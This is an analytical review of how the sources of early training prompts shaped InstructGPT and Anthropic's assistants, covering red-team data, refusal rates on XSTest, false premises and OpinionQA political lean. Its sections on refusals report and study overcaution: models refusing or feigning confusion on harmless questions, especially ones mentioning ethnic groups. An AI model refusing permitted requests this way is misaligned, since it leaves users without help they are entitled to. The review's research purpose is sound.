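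Anthropic's data is harder to compare with later use because none of its auditors used categories like these. Its cooking, history and holiday questions would fit under Seeking Information or Practical Guidance, and requests for information were the largest part of the data in the audit by Obi and colleagues. Fiction was the least common kind of writing on ChatGPT, which is consistent with GPT-4 finding few creative answers in Anthropic's data. The researchers suggested that workers paste in text and have the model transform it, and this turned out to be a very common use. The red-team prompts are an exception, because attempts to provoke the model are probably well below a quarter of public use, though their exact share is unknown because ChatGPT's scheme has no category for them.

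### One long prompt or many short messages

OpenAI's early customers had to put everything into one text box. To get a conversation, they typed a description of the chatbot and a few invented turns, then let the model write the next line. That is why their chat prompts were so long. ChatGPT keeps the earlier turns, so a person can type very little. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user who asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then types "10 more," which makes sense only after the first message.

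Chat users also don't need to type the start of a text for the model to continue, as some of OpenAI's early customers still did. Over the period, 11% of ChatGPT messages were classed as Expressing, meaning that the user wanted neither information nor a task done. A message saying that the user had an awesome day doesn't clearly fit any of InstructGPT's ten categories, except perhaps chat.

Anthropic's data is closer to ChatGPT use in this respect, since its crowdworkers also used a chat window and a typical conversation had about four prompts. Chatterji and colleagues publish no figures for the length of messages or conversations, so the lengths can't be compared numerically.

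### What caused the gap

The most obvious explanation is that different people want different things. Chatterji and colleagues tested this by having a data company match about 130,000 ChatGPT users with public information about their jobs and education. They had a usable occupation for about 40,000 of these users and classified up to six conversations from each. They saw results only for groups of at least 100 people.

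| Occupation | Messages related to work | Technical Help among work messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-related | 57% | 37% |
| Management and business | 50% | about 8% |
| Engineering and science | 48% | 16% |
| Other professional | 44% | about 8% |
| Nonprofessional | 40% | about 8% |

Technical requests varied widely by occupation, but writing made up a similar share of work messages (49–52%) in three of the occupational groups. Adjusting for age, education, inferred gender, seniority, industry and company size changed the topic differences between occupations only modestly. Topics varied little with education, except that more educated people asked for more writing. People with typically feminine names were more likely to ask for writing and practical guidance, while those with typically masculine names were more likely to ask for technical help, information and multimedia.

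This is decent evidence that what users ask depends on who they are, but the effect is uneven. The people in this sample may also differ from other users, because their job details were publicly available.

Changes in the same people's behavior seem at least as important. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fall in the work share mainly to changes within groups of users who had signed up at about the same time. Newer groups did use ChatGPT more for personal matters, but the non-work share among people who had joined by mid-2024 rose almost as much as it did among all users. The work share fell 20 points in one year, while on the table's figures, replacing a user base entirely of computer specialists with one entirely of nonprofessional workers would lower it by only 17 points.

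That comparison is limited because a group's messages can change when its members change their habits or when some leave or move their work to a company account. All of these people were also already using a chat assistant, so the trend isn't direct evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI's 2021 customers had received ChatGPT.

Better models and new features explain some of the changes in behavior. Multimedia use is the clearest case. It jumped in April 2025, just after OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and then settled at a higher level than before. InstructGPT produced only text, so none of the 2022 prompts could have asked it for a picture, whoever wrote them. Chatterji and colleagues also find that every group of users sent more messages over time, which they attribute to both improved models and people gradually discovering new uses.

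In later data from OpenAI, people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first four weeks, and were sending 50% more messages a day. This fits the idea that people discover new uses over time, but the number of kinds tried is a running total, so it was bound to rise somewhat.

The chat window almost certainly explains the shorter follow-ups and the decline of text for the model to continue. Its effect on what people write about is less certain. A window that looks like a messaging app may encourage people to mention their day or their marriage, but ChatGPT also brought a better model, a free plan and a far larger public at about the same time. Separating these causes would require an experiment in which the same people used the same model through both a completion page and a chat window.

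*Payment* matters mainly for Anthropic's data. The company's paid workers had to find subjects to write about even when they had no question of their own. They also worked under instructions, and the instruction to attack the model accounts for the largest single difference between Anthropic's prompts and ordinary use. Because that difference came from how the company designed the tasks, hiring a more representative group of workers would not have removed it.

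## Effects on the tasks early assistants did well or badly

If the source of the prompts matters much, it should affect what the finished assistants could do. In one large, relevant study, OpenAI's researchers compared their InstructGPT model with versions of GPT-3 they had tuned on two public collections of tasks that looked very different from their customers' requests.

### InstructGPT against models tuned on public tasks

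The FLAN and T0 collections combine many academic language datasets with a written instruction for each task. An item might ask whether a film review is positive, or what a passage says about a battle. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes tuning the largest GPT-3 model separately on about a million examples from each collection and keeping the version from each that InstructGPT's reward model scored highest. Labelers compared answers to prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each plus or minus 4 points.

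Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for this result. Academic datasets favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended text. The researchers also think it is hard to build academic datasets with enough variety in the inputs that real users care about.

Both reasons are about prompts, but the models also differed in other ways. Labelers wrote full replies for InstructGPT, whereas the correct answer in a classification dataset may be a single word. Unlike the other two models, InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning. The test used OpenAI's customers and labelers, the same kinds of people who had supplied InstructGPT's training data, so a test made of academic tasks could have turned out differently.

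The team removed one of these differences in a second set of results by comparing each model with its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, which was trained on labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts.

| Model | Training | How often labelers preferred it to the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| T0 model | Imitation, about 1 million examples | 26.8% |
| FLAN model | Imitation, about 1 million examples | 29.8% |
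| InstructGPT | SFT, then comparisons and reinforcement learning | 73.4% |

Labelers preferred the SFT model to the FLAN model about 70% of the time, although the FLAN model was trained on nearly 80 times as many examples. Reinforcement learning can't explain this preference, because neither model was trained with it. Customers' prompts can't explain much of it either, since labelers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts.

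Customers contributed mainly to the next step, from the SFT model to InstructGPT. They supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts, and labelers preferred the result 73% of the time. But this step also introduced human rankings and a new training method. The comparison is good evidence that a small set of varied requests with careful answers can serve OpenAI's customers better than a huge set of academic tasks, but it doesn't show that customers wrote better training prompts than another group would have.

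After reinforcement learning on customers' requests, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and translation from French to English. The mix of prompts may be a cause, because questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6% of the customer prompts in the reward-model data.

However, the team reduced the declines on every test without new prompts, by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, while scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below it. A stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model worked less well and never fully restored the DROP score. The declines therefore probably came partly from the model losing some of what it had learned in pretraining, which could happen with almost any limited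 set of prompts.

### False premises

InstructGPT often accepted false premises in questions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. They suspected this happened because few of its training prompts contained false premises, and they expected that deliberately collecting such prompts would greatly reduce the problem.

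Anthropic came close to trying this remedy when its researchers suggested nonsense questions to the select crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues later asked their final model the sock question. It replied that the user must have misunderstood and that eating socks isn't important, as the missing-prompts explanation would predict. But it then said, probably falsely, that sock-eating was an internet meme in which people post pictures of themselves to mock new age spirituality.

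One question is weak evidence, and the comparison favors Anthropic. Bai and colleagues warn that OpenAI probably picked some of its published examples to show bad behavior, whereas Anthropic's answer was the median of 17, as ranked by its own preference model. Anthropic also told its workers to be very careful not to reward false statements, while OpenAI told its labelers to reward modesty about what the model knew. OpenAI's instruction may have encouraged the noncommittal list of theories.

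Neither paper reports how often its model accepted false premises across a set of questions that contained them. The closest measure is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions rather than whether they accept nonsensical premises. On that test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and Anthropic's large models also improved with RLHF. The missing-prompts explanation is plausible, but neither company tested it directly.

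Ouyang and colleagues describe two other common mistakes and attribute neither to the prompts. InstructGPT sometimes replied to a simple question by saying that there was no one answer, which they trace partly to the instructions they gave labelers. It also handled requests with several constraints poorly, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. More than a quarter of the reward model's training prompts set explicit constraints, although prompts with several constraints may have been much rarer.

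### How red-team prompts led to refusals

When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested several methods, while Anthropic's model refused and called itself "just a chatbot designed to help with simple product queries." Anthropic had collected tens of thousands of red-team comparisons, whereas OpenAI had not collected red-team prompts and had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training.

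These comparisons taught Anthropic's models to refuse, but at first much too broadly. Bai and colleagues found that many of their earlier models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, a model might recommend therapy whenever someone expressed any displeasure.

The researchers' explanation is that refusing is easy. To score well on a red-team prompt, a model probably needs only to recognize that the request is harmful and reply "I can't answer that," whereas a helpful answer requires knowing something about the subject. Consistent with this, by the end of training the assistant's harmlessness scores were at the top of the range found in the red-team data, while its helpfulness scores were still within the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

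Another of their experiments suggests that harmful requests were easy to recognize. The team recorded a model's internal activations for each prompt and measured how far they lay from those for typical helpfulness prompts. When a red-team prompt was randomly paired with a helpfulness prompt, the red-team prompt lay farther away about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This method used no red-team examples. A similar method that used ten reached 94%.

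The red-team task added to the problem because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer. After the first turn, the data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, so the models could learn what to avoid but not what to do instead. Bai and colleagues would have liked a model to act like a "hostage negotiator," explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the person to drop it.

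The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This is fairly direct evidence that the mix of prompts affected how the assistant behaved, although the researchers give no figure for the improvement. The team suspects that the high share of helpfulness prompts is also why the final assistant did not get better during training at telling the more harmless answer from the more harmful one.

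The team tested mixtures of the two kinds of data more systematically on preference models, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons and varying the helpfulness share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Models trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons probably learns to favor the more cooperative answer, which is often the more harmful one when the request is an attack.

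The team's other test gave the red-team comparisons extra weight. Average accuracy across helpfulness and red-team comparisons was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with 1, which makes sense because the data contained more helpfulness comparisons. Both tests simultaneously changed the prompts, the answers and the question workers had to judge, so they show that the mix of tasks matters, especially for small models, but not how much of the effect came from the prompts.

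### "I am just an AI assistant"

Some of this caution remained in Anthropic's final model. Bai and colleagues print its answers to 40 sensitive questions written by other researchers, again choosing the median of 17 answers to each. Nine of the answers contain "I don't understand the question." Twelve describe the speaker as an AI or an automated assistant, sometimes before giving advice. For example, the answer to a question about whether white people are superior is a refusal that begins "I am just an AI assistant." Several answers to questions about politics are similar.

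The model seems to have refused questions based more on how sensitive they sounded than on how much harm a bad answer could do. It replied that it didn't understand when a user asked about joining ISIS, and also when a user asked what to do about not wanting to live anymore. But when asked about essential oils for a kidney infection, it recommended oregano and clove oil and didn't suggest seeing a doctor.

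The replies about not understanding probably come from the training data. Nearly half of the preferred answers that Chehbouni and colleagues read in the red-team data were unhelpful, often because the assistant was confused. The preference model was therefore trained on many comparisons in which a confused answer beat a harmful one. The model learned to favor confused answers because the answers to choose from were poor, and the same red-team prompts could have produced better training data if they had been paired with better answers.

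### Refusal rates with and without the red-team data

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what models learn from the released data by training GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on it. They chose these older open models, which had not had extensive safety training, so that any refusals would probably come from Anthropic's data. They trained three versions of each model: one on the helpfulness part only, one on the full dataset, and one on the filtered dataset, which leaves out pairs whose prompts contained any of the 50 identity terms.

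The team then tested each version on XSTest, a set of unsafe questions and of safe ones that a model might refuse because of their keywords or topics. It generated 25 answers to each question and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry." The last column below shows the refusal rate on unsafe questions minus the rate on safe ones.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe questions | Refused unsafe questions | Difference (points) |
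|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% | −0.02 |
| | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% | 27.50 |
| | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% | 26.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% | 1.32 |
| | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% | 28.24 |
| | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% | 22.17 |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% | 0.85 |
| | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% | 36.59 |
| | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% | 37.89 |

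Nearly all the refusals came from adding the red-team data. With it, the models refused roughly half of the unsafe questions, but also between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Some of these refusals were confusion, and the models often apologized for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

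The filtered version comes closer to testing the effect of the prompts, because the team chose which pairs to remove by looking only at the prompts. Without those pairs, GPT-2's refusal rate fell by about 11 percentage points on safe questions, but also by 12 on unsafe ones. The difference between the two rates hardly changed for GPT-2 or OPT, and it shrank for Pythia. Removing the prompts therefore seems to have made the models less likely to refuse in general, without making them better at distinguishing safe questions from unsafe ones.

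The effect of the identity terms is clearer in a second test. The team put each of the 50 terms into each of 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older," two terms that are more common in the helpfulness data. After filtering, the refusal rates fell for almost all of the terms.

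This is some of the best evidence that the content of the early prompts affected how a model responded to later users. The crowdworkers who attacked the model often mentioned certain groups, and the models then became less likely to answer harmless questions about some groups than about others. Still, filtering removed the answers along with the prompts. The models were also small, and in Anthropic's tests large preference models handled mixed data much better.

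Researchers disagree about how much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from the data. Half of the papers in Chehbouni and colleagues' survey treat the conflict as a necessary result of making models safe. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that much of it comes from oversimplified goals and poor data, since a model can be safe without refusing a harmless question that mentions an ethnic group. Bai and colleagues also attribute part of the conflict to how they collected their data, but they expect some real conflict to remain. They seem to be right about requests for help with a crime, because an assistant can't both fully help and avoid harm. Refusing the harmless questions in XSTest looks more like a problem that better data could fix.

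### Abilities that carried over to unfamiliar requests

Other results suggest that the early prompts did not limit the assistants very much. InstructGPT did well on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to its training and on prompts written for the older GPT-3 models. It also improved on tasks that were rare in its data. Summarization and questions about a supplied text together made up only about 7% of the customer prompts used for the reward model. Yet on tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, such as summarization, 41% of GPT-3's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's.

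InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and InstructGPT gave an explanation.

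These are chosen examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the model succeeded. They noticed that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 could also do such tasks with more careful prompting, so the training probably taught the model to treat text as a request, which is useful whatever the subject, rather than teaching it French or programming.

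A comparison with prompted GPT-3 supports this reading. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before a customer's request. With the winning text, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 71% of the time, compared with 85% without it. A short piece of text, with no training on customer prompts, therefore recovered part of what InstructGPT's training had achieved.

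Anthropic measured the effect on code more carefully. Bai and colleagues took models already tuned on Python code, gave them the usual training on crowdworkers' conversations, which contained very little programming, and tested them on HumanEval, where a model completes a Python function from its description. The training made small models worse and large ones better, but the gain was modest. Placing a few example conversations before each problem, some of them about code, worked slightly better than the training. The trained models also had no advantage over their starting versions when the prompt included code with errors.

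Another Anthropic result suggests that who writes the test prompts can still affect which assistant looks better. Crowdworkers compared the models' responses with those of professional writers, using prompts the writers had made up. They preferred the responses of the model trained to be both helpful and harmless to the writers' 56% of the time, but those of the model trained only to be helpful just 51% of the time. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they usually favored the helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues think the order changed because the writers' prompts were unlike the conversations crowdworkers usually had, though the gap between the models was small.

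In Bai and colleagues' study, the preference model predicted larger improvements during training than crowdworkers saw when they talked to the assistant. The predictions were based on the assistant's answers to stored conversations that other models had helped produce. In the live test, the earlier answers in each conversation came from the models being compared. Bai and colleagues found that this difference explained a significant part of the error. Crowdworkers took part in both the stored and live conversations, so the difference was probably much smaller than that between conversations with crowdworkers and conversations with the general public.

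### Customers who found the models less creative

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that some customers found the tuned models less creative. A shortage of creative prompts is not an obvious explanation, since generation was the largest category of customer prompts, though some of those prompts asked for business writing.

The training method may be a better explanation. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically makes a language model's outputs much less varied. Ranking answers to one prompt at a time could reduce the variety further. If a thousand customers ask for a bedtime story and all get one about a brave little fox, each story might still win its comparison. A different mix of prompts might not change that. OpenAI's remark doesn't include the number of customers who complained or what they had asked for, so it is only a reason to look for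 an effect.

### Experiments that change the prompts

To isolate the effect of the prompts, researchers have to change them and keep everything else the same. This is easiest in the reinforcement learning stage, where a developer can use new prompts without collecting new human judgments.

In Anthropic's original project, Bai and colleagues showed a large language model about ten good requests written by people and had it write more in the same style. Reinforcement learning on these prompts improved the assistant about as efficiently as training on the crowdworkers' own prompts. The team then combined 137,000 prompts from crowdworkers with 369,000 from the language model, so the language model wrote about 73% of the prompts in this stage.

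The result suggests that who wrote a prompt matters little if the content is similar. It is weaker evidence about prompts with different content, because the language model was imitating people's requests. The researchers give no figure for how close the two results were.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes an experiment with prompts that differed more in content. The researchers used three sets of prompts for reinforcement learning: training questions from GSM, a test of school-level math word problems; math questions from various datasets; and 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained models on each set with several reward models, then tested them on GSM.

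Accuracy improved significantly when training used the GSM questions with either of two 70-billion-parameter reward models. The best model rose from 46% before reinforcement learning to 62%. This 16-point gain overstates the effect of the prompts if training on the other sets also helped. The prompts also closely matched the test, which is when a change of prompts should help most.

A smaller reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on UltraFeedback and gave the opposite result. The assistant did worse when the prompts came from outside UltraFeedback, even though those prompts and the test were both about math. The researchers think this reward model may have been poor at scoring answers to unfamiliar prompts. InstructGPT's reward model had only 6 billion parameters. If it had the same weakness, adding more varied prompts only to the reinforcement learning stage might not have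 helped, because the reward model would also have needed comparisons on those prompts. But reward models have changed a lot since 2022, so the number of parameters is only a rough guide.

Changing only the prompts is harder in direct preference optimization (DPO), because each new prompt brings a new pair of answers. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* reports that a model trained on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, along with their labeled answers, did better than one trained on the whole dataset. High preference variance means that some of the possible answers to a prompt are clearly better than others. The full-data model reached its best result after 64.4% of the data, so the selected prompts produced a better model from less than a sixth as much data.

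The same paper tests the idea on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and the WebGPT comparisons. The researchers used three reward models of different sizes to select prompts for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Choosing prompts by preference variance consistently worked better than choosing them by the gap in reward between two answers. A developer's choice among crowdworkers' prompts can therefore affect how well the trained model performs. But the researchers chose prompts for how much a model could learn from them, and those prompts aren't necessarily closer to what the public asks.

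*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found that hard prompts contributed little to self-play training, in which a model learns from comparisons between its own answers. The study treated a prompt as hard if several sampled answers to it had a low average reward. Some attempts to make hard prompts contribute more failed. If the same was true in 2022, adding requests that the early assistants could not yet handle might have done little good, even if those requests filled a gap in the data, because a model may learn almost nothing from a prompt when all of its answers are bad.

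Changes in the answers may explain part of what these DPO experiments found. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and tests on several tasks that the result depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones. This fits the refusals in Anthropic's models. The preferred answers to red-team prompts were mostly harmful or unhelpful, so better answers to the same prompts might have improved the assistant more than new prompts from a more representative group of people.

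## Effects on the opinions early assistants expressed

Some questions, such as whether the country needs stricter gun laws, have no correct answer, and any reply will suit some people's views better than others'. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared early models' answers to such questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's newest model at the time agreed more with liberals than with conservatives. The people who contributed to its training data may have caused this.

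### How OpinionQA measures agreement

The researchers built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, relationships and trust in science. Pew recorded each respondent's age, income, religion and politics, so the researchers could work out how each group had answered. They tested nine models from the AI developers OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters.

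The researchers gave each model a question with lettered answers and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They then excluded the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. The results look like those of a poll, with 20% for one answer and 40% for another, although the model never wrote a sentence about the subject.

To compare a model with a group, the researchers used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's probability would have to move along the scale of answers to match the group's. For ordered answers, this works out to

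$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |F_k - G_k|, \qquad \text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $F_k$ is the model's total probability for the first $k$ answers, and $G_k$ is the share of the group that chose one of those answers. A model's agreement score is the average over all questions. It is 1 if the two sets of answers match exactly and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale on every question.

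Suppose the question is how much people trust scientists, and the answers are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Model | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |

The group's running totals are 50%, 80% and 95%, and the model's are 20%, 60% and 90%. The differences are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to a distance of 0.55. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance, gives 0.18, and subtracting that from 1 gives an agreement of 0.82.

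Unlike simpler measures, this one treats "a fair amount" as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. But it also penalizes a model for being too certain. A model that always answered "a great deal," the group's most popular choice, would score only 0.75, the same as a model that gave every answer a probability of 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a model's answers are too concentrated, even if they lean the same way as the group's.

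### Agreement fell with everyone, but unevenly

The table compares davinci, the largest original GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-003, the newest OpenAI model in the study. OpenAI had only pretrained davinci, but had also tuned text-davinci-003 with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
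| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.716 | −0.051 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 | −0.093 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | −0.095 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | −0.072 |

Davinci's answers were about equally close to those of liberals and the very conservative. Text-davinci-003's answers were less close to those of both groups, but its agreement score fell twice as far for the very conservative. This left a gap of 0.060, or 0.18 of a step along the scale on a question with four answers. The gap is small on any one question, but it is an average over nearly 1,500 questions, many of which have little to do with politics.

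Davinci's answers were closer to those of poorer and less educated people, while text-davinci-003's were closer to those of richer and more educated people. Text-davinci-003's answers were also closer to those of agnostics (0.716) and atheists (0.713) than to those of Protestants (0.694) or Roman Catholics (0.701). Santurkar and colleagues describe the answers of OpenAI's tuned models as further from those of Buddhists, Muslims and Hindus as well. That description fits an earlier model, text-davinci-002, better than text-davinci-003, whose answers were closer to those of Buddhists (0.709) and Hindus (0.706) than to those of Protestants.

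None of the nine models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change.

"Liberal" also describes an average across topics. On religion, the answers of both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to those of conservatives. The group whose answers were closest to text-davinci-003's overall was also the closest on a given topic 57.5% of the time, about the same as for davinci.

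### A slight lean can turn into a near-certain answer

Text-davinci-003 typically gave a single answer more than 99% probability. It did so for approval of Joe Biden, for example, although many Democrats did not approve of him. This concentration explains part of the drop in agreement and could also explain part of the political gap.

Take an invented yes-or-no question to which 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives answer yes.

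| Model's probability of "yes" | Agreement with liberals | Agreement with conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The model favors the same answer in both rows. Greater certainty alone lowers its agreement with both groups and makes the gap ten times as large. The OpinionQA results show the same pattern.

RLHF is known to make models more certain of their answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* shows how this can happen with a calculation in which a 60–40 split among judges becomes a 98% probability of the majority's answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a similar effect in tests for social stereotypes, where InstructGPT became more certain of its choices when told to be respectful, whether or not those choices were stereotypical.

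However, training can only amplify a lean that already exists, and davinci had almost none overall. Ten times its gap of 0.002 is only 0.02, a third of the gap for text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues also compared text-davinci-003 with an exaggerated version of each political group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most popular answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. If training had only amplified random leanings on individual questions, the model would have matched conservatives about as often.

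Telling a model whose views to imitate did not solve the problem. The researchers asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans, Hindus or people without a high school education. Most models then agreed somewhat more with the group, but they still matched some groups better than others.

### The tested models had different bases and training

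OpenAI did not make text-davinci-003 by tuning davinci, so comparing the two is not a before-and-after test of human feedback. According to OpenAI's list of models, reproduced in an answer on Microsoft's support forum (*Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*), text-davinci-002 came from a newer base model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 was an improvement on text-davinci-002. The pretraining data for this series included text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

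The tuning methods differed too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning against a reward model for text-davinci-003, but not for text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002. Scale AI supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003. Its article *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that people had written and model answers that they had rated highly. Many people assumed that OpenAI had trained the two earlier models with RLHF until *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, corrected this.

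The next table gives the political gap for all nine models. A positive number means the model's answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of very conservative people.

| Model | Tuning after pretraining | Liberal | Very conservative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | 0.774 | 0.772 | +0.002 |
| text-davinci-001 | Imitation of good answers | 0.715 | 0.697 | +0.018 |
| text-davinci-002 | Imitation of good answers, newer base | 0.767 | 0.734 | +0.033 |
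| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning, newer base | 0.721 | 0.661 | +0.060 |
| ada | None | 0.798 | 0.811 | −0.013 |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned, details unclear | 0.696 | 0.702 | −0.006 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Probably none | 0.786 | 0.805 | −0.019 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Instruction tuning | 0.788 | 0.778 | +0.010 |
| j1-jumbo (AI21) | None | 0.792 | 0.797 | −0.005 |

The gap grew at each step in OpenAI's main series, by 0.016 from davinci to text-davinci-001, by 0.015 to text-davinci-002, and by 0.027 to text-davinci-003. The last step, which added reinforcement learning, was the largest, but more than half of the total increase came before it. Some of the increase at the middle step may come from text-davinci-002's new base model, which Santurkar and colleagues did not test. The published scores have no margins of error, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

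AI21's tuned model gave results broadly similar to those of the untuned models, but its gap was still 0.029 further in the liberal direction than j1-grande's. That difference is larger than the change from davinci to text-davinci-001, and AI21 presumably did not use OpenAI's customers or contractors. The shift therefore does not seem unique to the people behind InstructGPT, though AI21's own prompt writers and judges may have resembled them.

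The link to the early customers' prompts is also uncertain for the OpenAI models. OpenAI listed no close match on its API for the final InstructGPT model in the paper. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes a January 2022 note in which OpenAI said that the API versions had used the same human feedback data with a slightly different training method. The note predates text-davinci-003, which has the strongest liberal lean and the least well documented prompts. That model may have learned from newer prompts, including some from people who joined after OpenAI dropped its waitlist.

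The difference in methods also matters less than it first appears. A commenter on the post reports that Jan Leike of OpenAI, when asked which models had written the highly rated answers, said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their opinions by imitating their answers.

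### Similar findings for Anthropic's models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Anthropic's Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with questions that language models had written. According to Santurkar and colleagues, this paper and a later study by other researchers found that models trained on human feedback often took positions associated with the political left, for example on gun rights.

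This makes it less likely that the lean comes from a flaw in OpinionQA or from something only OpenAI did. But RLHF introduces new prompts, new judgments and a new training method at once, so a change in political answers after RLHF doesn't show which of them caused it. The causes are especially hard to separate at Anthropic, where the same people wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

Multiple-choice results may also differ from what users saw in conversation. Bai and colleagues' final assistant often avoided political questions by describing itself as just an AI assistant. In OpinionQA, tuned models rarely refused, in some cases only 1–2% of the time. A forced choice can reveal a lean that seldom appears in conversation, or create one where the model has almost no preference between the options. Santurkar and colleagues leave open how well their results apply to open-ended use.

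### From prompt writers to political answers

The prompt writers' opinions can explain the lean only if they differed from the public's, the prompts reflected them, and training rewarded answers that agreed with them. The effect must also have extended to questions like Pew's.

Hardly anything is known about the prompt writers' opinions. OpenAI published no figures on its customers' politics, and Anthropic's survey of its crowdworkers did not cover politics. A survey of Mechanical Turk workers would not be an adequate substitute, because the few people who did most of Anthropic's work may not have been typical Mechanical Turk workers.

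Few of the OpenAI prompts were requests for opinions. An example of such a request, made up by Ouyang and colleagues, is the question of who was the best human who ever lived. Labelers marked 7.7% of the prompts in the reward-model training data as requesting opinionated content and 1.1% as requesting a moral judgment. The share of opinionated requests was somewhat higher in the test prompts, at 11.2%. If the two training shares hold for the whole set of 33,207 prompts, they amount to about 2,600 and 370 prompts. Political prompts must have been a smaller group, since people also ask for opinions on films and restaurants.

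OpenAI also had labelers mark whether each answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. Such answers to customers' prompts were too rare for the researchers to find statistically significant differences between their models, so any effect of training on the model's opinions would have been hard to detect in customers' use of it.

A small number of prompts could still have a large effect if a model generalizes from them. A few hundred requests about immigration might influence how the model answers questions about policing or abortion. The prompts' low share is therefore a reason to doubt that they had much influence, but it doesn't rule out a large effect.

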